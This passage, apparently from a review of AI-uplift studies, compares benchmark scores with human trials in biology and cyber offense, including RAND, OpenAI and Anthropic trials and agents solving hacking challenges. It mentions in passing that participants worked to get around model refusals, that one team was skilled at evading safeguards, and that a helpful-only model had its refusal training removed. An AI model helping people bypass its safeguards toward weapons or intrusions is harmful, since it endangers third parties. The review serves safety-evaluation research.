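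Outside biosecurity, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK what might be wrong with the patient in a medical scenario and what the patient should do. Each person used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. That was significantly worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Exam questions about the same conditions didn't predict these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Simulated patients, where another model plays the user, did better than real people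 on average and poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Real users often left out important symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 70% of conversations, and many users then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A benchmark built from people's real prompts would detect the missing symptoms but not users' failure to pick the right suggestion. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

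### Why novices fell short of the models

Zhang and colleagues mainly blame under-reliance, meaning that people trusted the models less than the models' accuracy warranted. For example, if a model correctly marks three of a question's five statements as true, a novice who misreads a website and drops one of the three gets no credit. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when they compared several. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

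Under-reliance probably explains part of the gap, but hindsight explains some of it too. The novices were compared with the best model on each benchmark, which was identified only after marking, so they didn't know which model to rely on. A novice who copied from a randomly chosen model would, on average, get the models' average score. On the Human Pathogen test, novices scored 0.413 and the models averaged 0.411.

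Counting on under-reliance as a safeguard would be unwise, because people may learn to trust good models more as they get used to them. Their scores on tasks like these should then move closer to the models' own. But more trust wouldn't help them identify the wrong answers. Participants who had models and reported complete confidence were right only about 45% of the time, so someone who acted on such answers in a laboratory would waste a lot of effort.

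Refusals seem to have affected the models' own scores more than they affected people. When Zhang and colleagues ran four models alone on long-form virology, two refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. A person can rephrase a refused question or try another model, and 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. A developer who counts refusals as failures could therefore record a low score for a model that helps its users a lot, which looks like one of the easiest ways to produce a false negative.

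The 89.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though. An AI annotator produced it from what participants wrote, and many of the tasks were ordinary biology that would rarely trigger a refusal. The same annotator recorded "LLM refusal" for 22% of people in the control condition, who had no model that could refuse them. This suggests it wasn't very reliable at identifying refusals.

Long-form virology, the one benchmark without a gain, has a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start and up to two hours to study it, so participants didn't need a model to find it. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, also says this probably reduced the benefit of having a model. Consistent with this, the group without models scored 0.582, far above the other scores for novices without models in the table.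 Having the paper doesn't explain why people with models did worse on three of the six parts, but with about 15 participants that could easily be chance. The team also accidentally left an instruction out of the human version of the last part and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria, so the human and model scores aren't strictly comparable.

Uplift depends partly on what people achieve without a model, which no automated benchmark measures. The same model could greatly help someone who starts from nothing but add little for someone who has already been given the right paper.

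### Earlier trials of weaker models

The study by Zhang and colleagues couldn't have revealed a false negative, because a screen would have flagged the models it used. The best trials to check for one are those from 2023 and 2024, when no stronger models were available to test.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports one of the largest desk-based biology trials. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group was randomly assigned to have both GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Participants had five hours to complete five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Experts who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

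GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes.

That correction reduces false alarms but increases misses, which is probably the wrong trade-off for a safety test. OpenAI made much the same point, warning that false negatives could do much more harm here than false positives. It also noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested. The groups were also small. By the standard formula, comparing two groups of 25 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations, and the correction raises that threshold. OpenAI concluded that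 GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which seems fair for the average participant.

The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% for the experts. OpenAI noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the model's safeguards. So the results can't show how much of the experts' larger gain came from knowing biology and how much came from using a model that refused less often.

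In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three had far more time to plan a fictional attack, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. RAND calls this a red-team exercise, but unlike most expert red-teaming it had a control group. The 12 main teams worked on four scenarios. For each, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet plus one of two models from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

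The plans averaged 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one (P = 0.64). The team scores that Mouton and colleagues published give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The sample was very small, at twelve teams, but the result is still informative because even a gain of 0.8 points would bring the average plan to only about 4.3, and a 4 on RAND's scale means a plan with multiple flaws.

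A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. RAND added three teams, all with access to models. Two had little experience of either biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around safeguards and produced the best plan, scoring 5.24. But it owed this mainly to careful reading of published papers, and the judges scored its plan without the discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

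Refusals also hindered the teams in this study. One of the two models refused so many questions that its teams often went back to ordinary internet searches. The other refused less often, but its users spent time checking its answers. The study tested both models with their safeguards on, so its results are weaker evidence of what the models could have done without them.

Meta's trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) was much shorter. Two-person teams with low or moderate skill worked through six-hour scenarios about chemical and biological attacks, and Meta found no significant uplift. A missed danger would have been especially hard to correct because Meta let anyone download the model's weights.

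*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early evidence, concludes that every study with an internet-only comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. That isn't quite right for RAND's study, which found a slight difference in the opposite direction, but the review is right overall that the effects were small and inconclusive.

It's harder to say exactly how well these models would have done on biology benchmarks. OpenAI gave no biology benchmark score for GPT-4 alongside its trial. RAND called its models only LLM A and LLM B, so outsiders can't look up their scores. WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT all came out after both studies. The nearest evidence here for Llama 3 is a medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which a Llama 3 model working alone named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases, the best result of the three models. Llama 3 might therefore have scored high enough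 to be flagged on an easy test of knowledge, but probably not on one as hard as VCT.

If all four models would have scored below an expert-level cut-off on a hard test, they are rare examples of models that a screen would have cleared but that researchers tested with people anyway. None of the results looks like a serious false negative. The closest is the result for biologists using GPT-4, where OpenAI paired skilled users with a model that didn't refuse. That combination is probably the best place to start looking for false negatives among weaker models today.

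## Cyber trials with human participants

In biology, somebody has to do the laboratory work, so a model can rarely finish the job alone. In cyber, it often can if it has tools for running commands and not just a chat window. A person may then add little or even hinder the model, so a trial with human participants can show less danger than an automated test of the same model.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

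The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers who aren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. About half of the 157 participants had access to AI models. Some participants were novices, and others were "technical participants" with more relevant skills. The models, which participants used as chatbots, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

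The participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions that led them through an attack on a practice system from start to finish. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND's estimates of how much AI raised completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

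An uplift of 18 points would matter if it were real, but a trial of this size can't measure it precisely. If half the participants were novices, there would be about 39 in each group, and the margin of error would be roughly 15 to 22 points either way, depending on completion rates. The true uplift could be anywhere from near zero to near 40 points.

The harder chains are even less informative about the models, because when almost everyone fails a task, a useless model and one that gets people most of the way produce nearly the same result. The trial is decent evidence that these chatbots didn't turn novices into competent attackers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

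Completion times suggest that AI did help. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences weren't significant either. Because the comparison includes only people who finished, it would understate the speed-up if AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, since their times would raise the AI group's average.

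Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on but didn't help equally at every step. In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI similarly helped more novices start than finish. An automated benchmark can't measure this kind of help because it tests a model working alone, with no person to encourage.

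Refusals probably also lowered the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those (one in five people in the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups. As in RAND's biology study, the safeguards were on, so the trial probably understates what the models could do without them.

### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, repeated RAND's challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands and write code over many steps. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. Model usage for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get around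 processes that had hung.

The human result on the harder chains was therefore already out of date when RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Opus 4.6 was available by February, within weeks of the trial's end, and the re-run reflects AI capabilities as of April.

This is roughly what the pace of automated results would suggest. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the research firm Lyptus that puts the doubling time at 5.7 months. With doubling times of 4.7 to 5.7 months, the tasks that models can manage would have become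 three to four times as long between August 2025, when the trial's newest models were current, and the publication of its results nine months later.

The reason the agent did so much better than the people is less clear. Its models were newer and could run commands themselves, and RAND's researchers directed them instead of recruited participants. RAND doesn't report running Claude Code with the 2025 models or testing people who used the 2026 models as chatbots. Either test would help separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act alone.

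The agent's runs also weren't fully independent. In one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a danger in its own right, because real attackers could exploit systems whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. It also made at least one run easier than intended.

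The title of the RAND report slightly overstates what the experiment showed, since no novice took part in the re-run. The inference about novices is still strong, because the prompts required no expertise and anyone who can start an agent should be able to get roughly what it achieves alone. The main obstacles left are installing Claude Code, which RAND concedes may daunt some non-technical users, and noticing when it gets stuck.

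A follow-up trial could test this fairly cheaply by giving new novices Claude Code and RAND's existing challenges. Ideally it would have its own control group, but for the harder chains the 2025 control group would be almost sufficient. If almost nobody succeeded without AI in 2025 and most novices succeeded with an agent now, it would be hard to attribute the difference to anything but the agent. No randomised trial of novices with 2026 agents seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

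### One set of models, with and without people

Unlike RAND's two studies, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had access to AI models with the same models working alone on the same challenges. It studied 41 contestants at a live 24-hour university event with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. The contestants could use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 through a chat assistant. The researchers ran the three models alone using four agent programs, with up to three attempts per challenge.

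The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams. It needed about four hours of running time and $95 of model usage. Changing only the model inside this agent made a large difference:

| Model | Score of the best agent program | Average share of challenges solved, all four programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,900 | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4,300 | 35.3% |
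| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1,100 | 14.7% |

Opus 4.1's result is especially useful because RAND's trial also used the model. Working alone, Opus 4.1 would have placed fifth in this contest. RAND's participants, who had it as a chatbot, almost never completed the harder chains. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't treat RAND's result as evidence that a high automated score for Opus 4.1 was a false alarm. Giving people the model as a chatbot may have been a weak test of its abilities.

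The headline result of the contest comparison is the best of twelve combinations of model and agent program that Tang and colleagues tried. The contestants were mostly undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a contest. The study also had no randomised group without AI, so it can't give an uplift figure. However, three of the agent runs would have finished in the top five, which is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

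### Where people held the models back

Tang and colleagues read 2,299 chat messages to see how contestants used the AI. Before the contest, most said they would work with it by trial and error. During the contest, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction like "solve this". Contestants typically ran a suggested command and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a command. In effect, they were slowly relaying commands and output between the model and the computer, a step an agent doesn't need.

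Contestants with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Novice AI users' logs contained 91% of the refusals and other safeguard errors. For example, the model refused when one contestant asked outright for a target's social security number. Some of the refusals in RAND's trial may also have resulted from how participants phrased their requests.

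Among contestants who reported little security knowledge but high AI expertise, 91% solved several challenges, while 85% of those with neither solved at most one. This doesn't show that skill with AI can replace knowledge of security, because Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI. Contestants with high scores had therefore already practised what the contest tested.

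The participants thought less of the AI after the contest than before it. They complained about bad reasoning, made-up details and code that didn't work, although agents running the same models beat most of the human teams. In expert red-teaming too, a specialist who is unused to working with models could blame the model for failures that better prompts would have avoided.

One contestant earned the second-highest score among those with no experience by using the assistant as a teacher, repeatedly asking for explanations and applying them to the next task. Even so, this contestant's main difficulty was not knowing what to ask, and many novices in Active Site's cloning task had a similar problem.

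### Where people add something

A person working with an agent may achieve more than the agent's score alone would suggest. In Xi, Shao and colleagues' *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), teams in an international contest chose how much to leave to the AI. On the same 16 challenges, 17 teams that steered a model by hand solved an average of 2.7, two teams that let an agent work alone averaged 5.5, and three teams that combined the two approaches averaged 7.7.

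Five teams are too few to establish that combined teams do this much better. The teams also chose their own methods, so the combined teams may just have been the most skilled or put in the most work. Xi and colleagues counted only teams with at least one valid solution, which removed 16 of the 38 that took part and probably raised the averages. If the difference is real, a benchmark that tests models alone could produce false negatives.

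People most likely make a real contribution in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. In the contest that Xi and colleagues studied, agents working alone solved none of these challenges, while combined teams solved 44%. The result for agents alone is based on very little data, since only two agent teams attempted three challenges. It is consistent, though, with the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, where reverse engineering was the only category in which people had a higher success rate than agents, by about 10 percentage points.

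*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows a single novice working with an agent. The novice, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student with about six years of work experience in IT but none in hacking. She used an agent program, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. After practising on beginner tasks, she solved four of five challenges from Austria's national contest. She had not solved the fifth after 20 attempts and ten hours.

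She took seven hours on one beginner challenge, compared with an average of 1.8 for the contestants who answered a survey. This was partly because the agent couldn't use a standard tool properly and she had to do some of the work by hand. On a hard challenge, she took four hours and they averaged 7.7, though only four people reported trying it. So an older model in an agent program could help a determined beginner get quite far. But she was only one person, with a technical background, so her results don't show how often this would work, and nobody knows how she would have done without AI.

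A larger contest produced more data but no better comparison of teams with and without AI. Hack The Box, which runs a platform for hacking practice, reports that 87 of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge in its 72-hour NeuroGrid contest, compared with 441 of 958 teams without AI. People oversaw the agents. Teams with AI solved 27% of challenges, and human-only teams solved 16%.

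Journalists drew nearly opposite lessons from these results. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) stresses large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Both accounts could be right if weaker teams mainly solved more challenges and stronger teams mainly became faster. But because teams chose whether to bring an agent, neither account shows how much AI would help a given novice.

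The clearest statistical evidence of novice uplift comes from *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a small study by Che, Poveda and colleagues. ("Script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's programs.) In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attack tasks, with either code written by mid-2025 models or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

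A second analysis, which treated each of the eight tasks as one data point, gave a less certain result. It estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The code probably helps, but the benefit may depend on the task.

Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants closed 47% of the gap to the top performers, which fits the larger gains for novices in RAND's trial. If the researchers identified weaker participants by their scores without AI, some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

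### A model that did badly in both kinds of test

As in biology, older, weaker models are the best place to look for a false negative. Llama 3 405B is the best example in cyber because Meta tested it both with human participants and as an agent.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs in other areas. Each person spent an hour on a practice attack without a model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3. In the first hour they could use the open internet, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

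With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack in the hour with the model or the hour without it.

The small gain for novices is hard to interpret because everyone worked for an hour without the model and then for an hour with it. They could apply what they had learned in the first hour to the second, but some were short of time in the second hour because of meetings, and some didn't like to interrupt the model's long answers. Wan and colleagues say they could have detected only a large effect.

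In 85 test runs of a simulated ransomware attack, Llama 3 working alone could find services on the network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. A screen based on this test would have cleared the model. That looks like a true negative, since the human trial gives no strong reason to think otherwise, but both tests were weak. The automated test used no advanced prompting, and Wan and colleagues accept that a skilled user with a better set-up might have got more out of the model.

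A different automated test could have given the opposite answer, because Llama 3 405B did better than every other model tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, on a set of small programs with deliberate flaws. A developer who flagged any model that beat its competitors on this test would have sent Llama 3 for a human trial and found little uplift.

### Real networks and defenders

*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reports that an unskilled attacker breached 14 companies with the help of coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex. He also left some serious flaws in his own work. One would expect cases like this from the results of RAND's re-run, but a successful attack doesn't show how many other novices tried and failed.

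A month earlier, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people who had tested stronger cyber models in real environments were more impressed by how much human expertise was still needed to direct the models and check their findings. The two reports are compatible because a criminal can try many companies and pick the badly protected ones, while a professional tester usually has to work on a particular network and show that the findings are correct.

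RAND's challenges resemble badly protected companies, since nobody noticed the intrusion into the practice systems or tried to stop it. An agent that solves such a challenge in under an hour might set off an alarm within five minutes on a network with competent staff. AI may also be making those staff better at their jobs, but a test of attack alone can't measure that.

Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders. They expected models to saturate passive cyber ranges soon, and by December 2026 Kovacs (2026) had reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Tests with defenders would be more realistic, but they would cost more and be harder to compare. The same model could look dangerous against an inexperienced team and harmless against a good one, so evaluators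 would need to keep the standard of defence fairly constant across models.

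## Automated scores and human assessments of the same model in developers' reports

In the biology trials with 2025 models, participants usually switched between several models, so one model's benchmark score cannot be compared with the help that model gave. Some developers' system cards, the technical reports published with new models, allow a closer comparison because they contain both automated scores and human assessments of the same model. Anthropic's are the most useful because the company has put successive Claude models through the same virology tests and has repeated one uplift trial with several of them.

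Anthropic judges each model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1 (called ASL-3 in 2025), if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2 (called CBRN-4 in 2025), concerns novel weapons and much more capable teams. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model crossed the lower threshold, so it released the model with the matching safeguards. Its later frontier models have had similar safeguards, and the hard decisions since then have been about the higher threshold.

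### How the protocol trial works

Anthropic asks biologists with PhDs, none of them specialists in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recreating a difficult virus. Some use a Claude model and others have only the internet. They do no laboratory work. In recent rounds they had 16 hours, spread over three or four days. The model is a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so refusals should have little effect on the result.

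Graders score each protocol against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic reports the result as a fraction of the available points. Graders also check 18 places where a mistake would guarantee failure, and count the mistakes they find there as "critical failures". A protocol that earned 95% of the points but had one critical failure still wouldn't work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 names two results that the company had registered in advance as important signals: a mean score more than twice that of the internet-only group, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed both. Its users had a mean score of 0.668, 1.97 times that of the internet-only group, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

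These figures imply that the control group scored about 0.34, so one more percentage point in the Opus 4.5 group would have reached the twofold signal. The Opus 4.5 group had 10 people and the control group had 11, and Anthropic gives no confidence interval for the ratio. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 (a guess), the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. We therefore can't tell from this trial whether the true uplift was above or below twofold.

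Another weakness of the twofold signal is that it gets harder to reach as the control group improves. If people with only the internet scored above 0.5, no model could double their score.

Anthropic had run the trial before with weaker models. Participants using Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.403 with 9.57 critical failures, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 0.498 with 8.36. But the Opus 4 groups had two days, while the Opus 4.5 groups had four. The implied control score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34 between those two trials. If the extra time helped the control group and the model users equally, it accounts for roughly 40% of the apparent improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. The ratio of the model users' score to the control group's score rose only from 1.82 to 1.97.

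The next big improvement came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that its 12 users averaged 4.3 critical failures. That average would have triggered the signal registered for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had since lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, so Mythos Preview did not meet it.

This change has a reasonable explanation, although it looks like Anthropic adjusted the criterion to suit the result. Anthropic originally used the trial to test for the higher threshold. It later decided that the trial belonged with the lower threshold because the virus and the method were already published. Mythos Preview was getting the lower threshold's safeguards anyway. Anthropic had also warned in the Opus 4.5 card that it might change the pass mark. Because the mark can change, the trials' raw results are a better basis for validating a benchmark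 than whether a model "passed".

### Scores and results side by side

The table lists these results beside scores on two automated tests. On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, human experts average 0.221. In the long-form tasks, a model works through the design of a complex process in virology, and Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. The Opus 4.8 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from the card for Mythos Preview.

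| Model | VCT | Long-form tasks 1 and 2 | Mean critical failures, with number of users | Expert red-teaming | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | at most 0.429 | – | 8.36 | – | Lower-threshold safeguards as a precaution |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.477 | 0.845, 0.912 | 5.8 (10) | One expert: some credible new ideas | Below the higher threshold, but less clearly than Anthropic wanted |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.483 | 0.79, 0.91 | 6.6 (10) | Multiplies effort, no truly novel insights | – |
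| Mythos Preview | 0.574 | 0.81, 0.94 | 4.3 (12) | Median uplift 2 out of 4 | Below the higher threshold |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.470 | 0.77, 0.89 | Not run | Not run | Below the higher threshold, by comparison with Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.77, 0.91 | Not run | Strongest model the experts had evaluated | Near the higher threshold, but below it |

(Opus 4's VCT score is an upper limit. Anthropic gives 0.429, from the later Opus 4.1, as the highest score before Opus 4.5.)

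Every model in the table from Opus 4.5 onward scored more than twice the expert average on VCT, so an expert-level cut-off would have flagged all of them. The scores could still be useful if they ranked the models correctly.

Four models have both a protocol trial and at least a bound on their VCT score. Their order by VCT score is Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview. Their order in the trials is the same, except that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are swapped. This is weak evidence that VCT predicts trial results, because with only four models a random ranking would match at least this closely one time in six.

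A bigger problem is that ranking the four models by VCT score puts them in the order Anthropic released them. Guessing that newer models help more would have ranked them just as well, so these models give no evidence that VCT scores add any predictive information beyond the release date.

### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

The one pair in the wrong order is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it first appears. Opus 4.6 did beat Opus 4.5 on VCT, but by 0.006, or about two questions on the full 322-question test. The long-form scores don't help, since Anthropic reported the best of five attempts for Opus 4.5 and apparently used a different measure later. (It also wrote that Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both tasks, although the figures it gives for the first are 0.845 and 0.89.)

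Opus 4.6 was clearly better on another automated test, in which a model analyzes experimental data on RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will behave and designs better ones. But the test mainly measures data analysis and sequence design, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how well someone writes a virology protocol.

The difference in the trial is also small, with Opus 4.6's users averaging 6.6 critical failures and Opus 4.5's averaging 5.8. (The Mythos Preview card gives 5.6 for Opus 4.5, without explaining the change.) The best protocol written with Opus 4.6 had two critical failures, so the other nine must have averaged about seven. With that much variation, a gap of 0.8 between two groups of ten could easily be chance. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days to complete its 16 hours of work, one more than the Opus 4.6 group.

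Most likely, the two models were about equally helpful, and both VCT and the trial measured their helpfulness with some noise. The case is a better argument against drawing strong conclusions from small differences than against benchmarks in general.

The best protocols give a different impression from the averages. The best one written with Mythos Preview also had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6. If the worry is about what the most capable user could do, rather than the average one, the trial found no improvement between these two models. (A best result from ten or 12 people depends heavily on who happened to take part, though.)

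### When the model writes the protocol alone

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol five times as an agent, without a human participant. These protocols had three to five critical failures each and averaged 4.0, compared with 4.3 for the biologists who used the model. They ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' protocols.

An automated run of the trial's own task therefore came very close to the human average. VCT scores can't be compared with that average in the same way, because there is no known way to convert them into critical failures. *Section 2*, an unofficial transcription of the card's results, reports mean scores of 0.68 for the agent runs and 0.27 for the control group. The ratio is 2.5, but it compares a model working alone with people who had no model.

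Generalising from one model and five runs would be risky. The participants were biologists with PhDs, and novices might have done much worse with the same model. But the comparison is inexpensive to repeat once a developer has run a trial and written its rubric. The developer could run every later model on the task as an agent and occasionally check whether people using the model still get similar results.

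### What the expert red-teamers concluded

Anthropic's red-teaming panels have varied a lot, and for Opus 4.5 the panel was one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days with the model and wrote a report. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.5 came up with some creative ideas that the expert found credible, and it made fewer critical errors. It also improved on its predecessors in the protocol trial. Its automated scores rose less, and Anthropic summarised them as equal to or slightly better than those of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

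The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also red-teamed Opus 4.5 over one week. Anthropic doesn't publish the center's conclusions separately. It says that outside red-teamers as a whole found some increase in risk, but too little to require more protection. Government organisations also had access to Mythos Preview, and the model's card reports no biology results from them. The government findings may have influenced Anthropic's decisions, but outsiders can't compare them with the benchmark scores.

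For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited more than a dozen experts and gave them a scale for uplift:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search |
| 1 | Comparable to a specialist with one or two years of experience |
| 2 | Specific help that saves an expert meaningful time |
| 3 | Comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare, crucial insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer |

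The experts also used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate the feasibility of the plans they developed with the model. Anthropic treats a median uplift score of 2 as a meaningful signal for the lower threshold. For the higher threshold, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give the model an uplift score of 4.

The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave the model a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts said it could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and presented guesses as confidently as facts. Some of them had also tested Opus 4.6, and two of these gave the same scenario a higher feasibility score than they had with Opus 4.6.

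The red-teamers noticed some improvement over Opus 4.6, and the protocol trial found a larger one. But in another human assessment, ten biologists with PhDs each used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to develop a scenario for a biological catastrophe. Outside graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and considered the results consistent with those of earlier models.

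The VCT score had meanwhile risen from 0.483 to 0.574, which was in line with the result of the protocol trial but not with that of the scenario trial. A plausible explanation is that VCT and the protocol trial both reward knowledge of published work, where Mythos Preview had improved, while developing a new scenario depends more on telling good ideas from bad ones. Both the graders and the red-teamers found the model weak at this.

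Red-teamers' ratings have their own bias. Several experts independently noticed that the model seemed most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly because people don't recognise mistakes outside their own field. An expert could therefore give a high score to help that a specialist in the relevant field would have rejected. The protocol trial is less vulnerable to this bias because graders mark the finished work against a rubric.

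### Better reviews without better scores

The virology test scores and the experts' assessments differed more clearly for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on VCT (0.56 against 0.57) and on both long-form tasks, but the experts described it as the strongest model they had evaluated. A separate panel run by the consultancy Deloitte also found it better overall than Mythos Preview, with more realistic plans and better criticism of its own work.

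Anthropic attributes the lower long-form scores to the grading. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that earn points under the rubric but that an expert reader might not need. That seems plausible, and it means a change in a model's writing style can lower its score even when its ability hasn't declined.

Results from newer automated tests, which Anthropic designed with the higher threshold in mind, matched the experts' assessments more closely than results from VCT and the long-form tasks, which suggested no change. The newer tests use unpublished data, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In one, models had to predict which modified shells of a harmless type of virus would assemble correctly, and Mythos 5 had the highest median score under every condition. When Anthropic supplied training data that could mislead the models, several other models got worse,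 but Mythos 5 didn't.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the protocol trial with a different exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

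Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be near the higher threshold, since it suggests that Mythos 5 can stand in for specialist knowledge. The evidence is still thin. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

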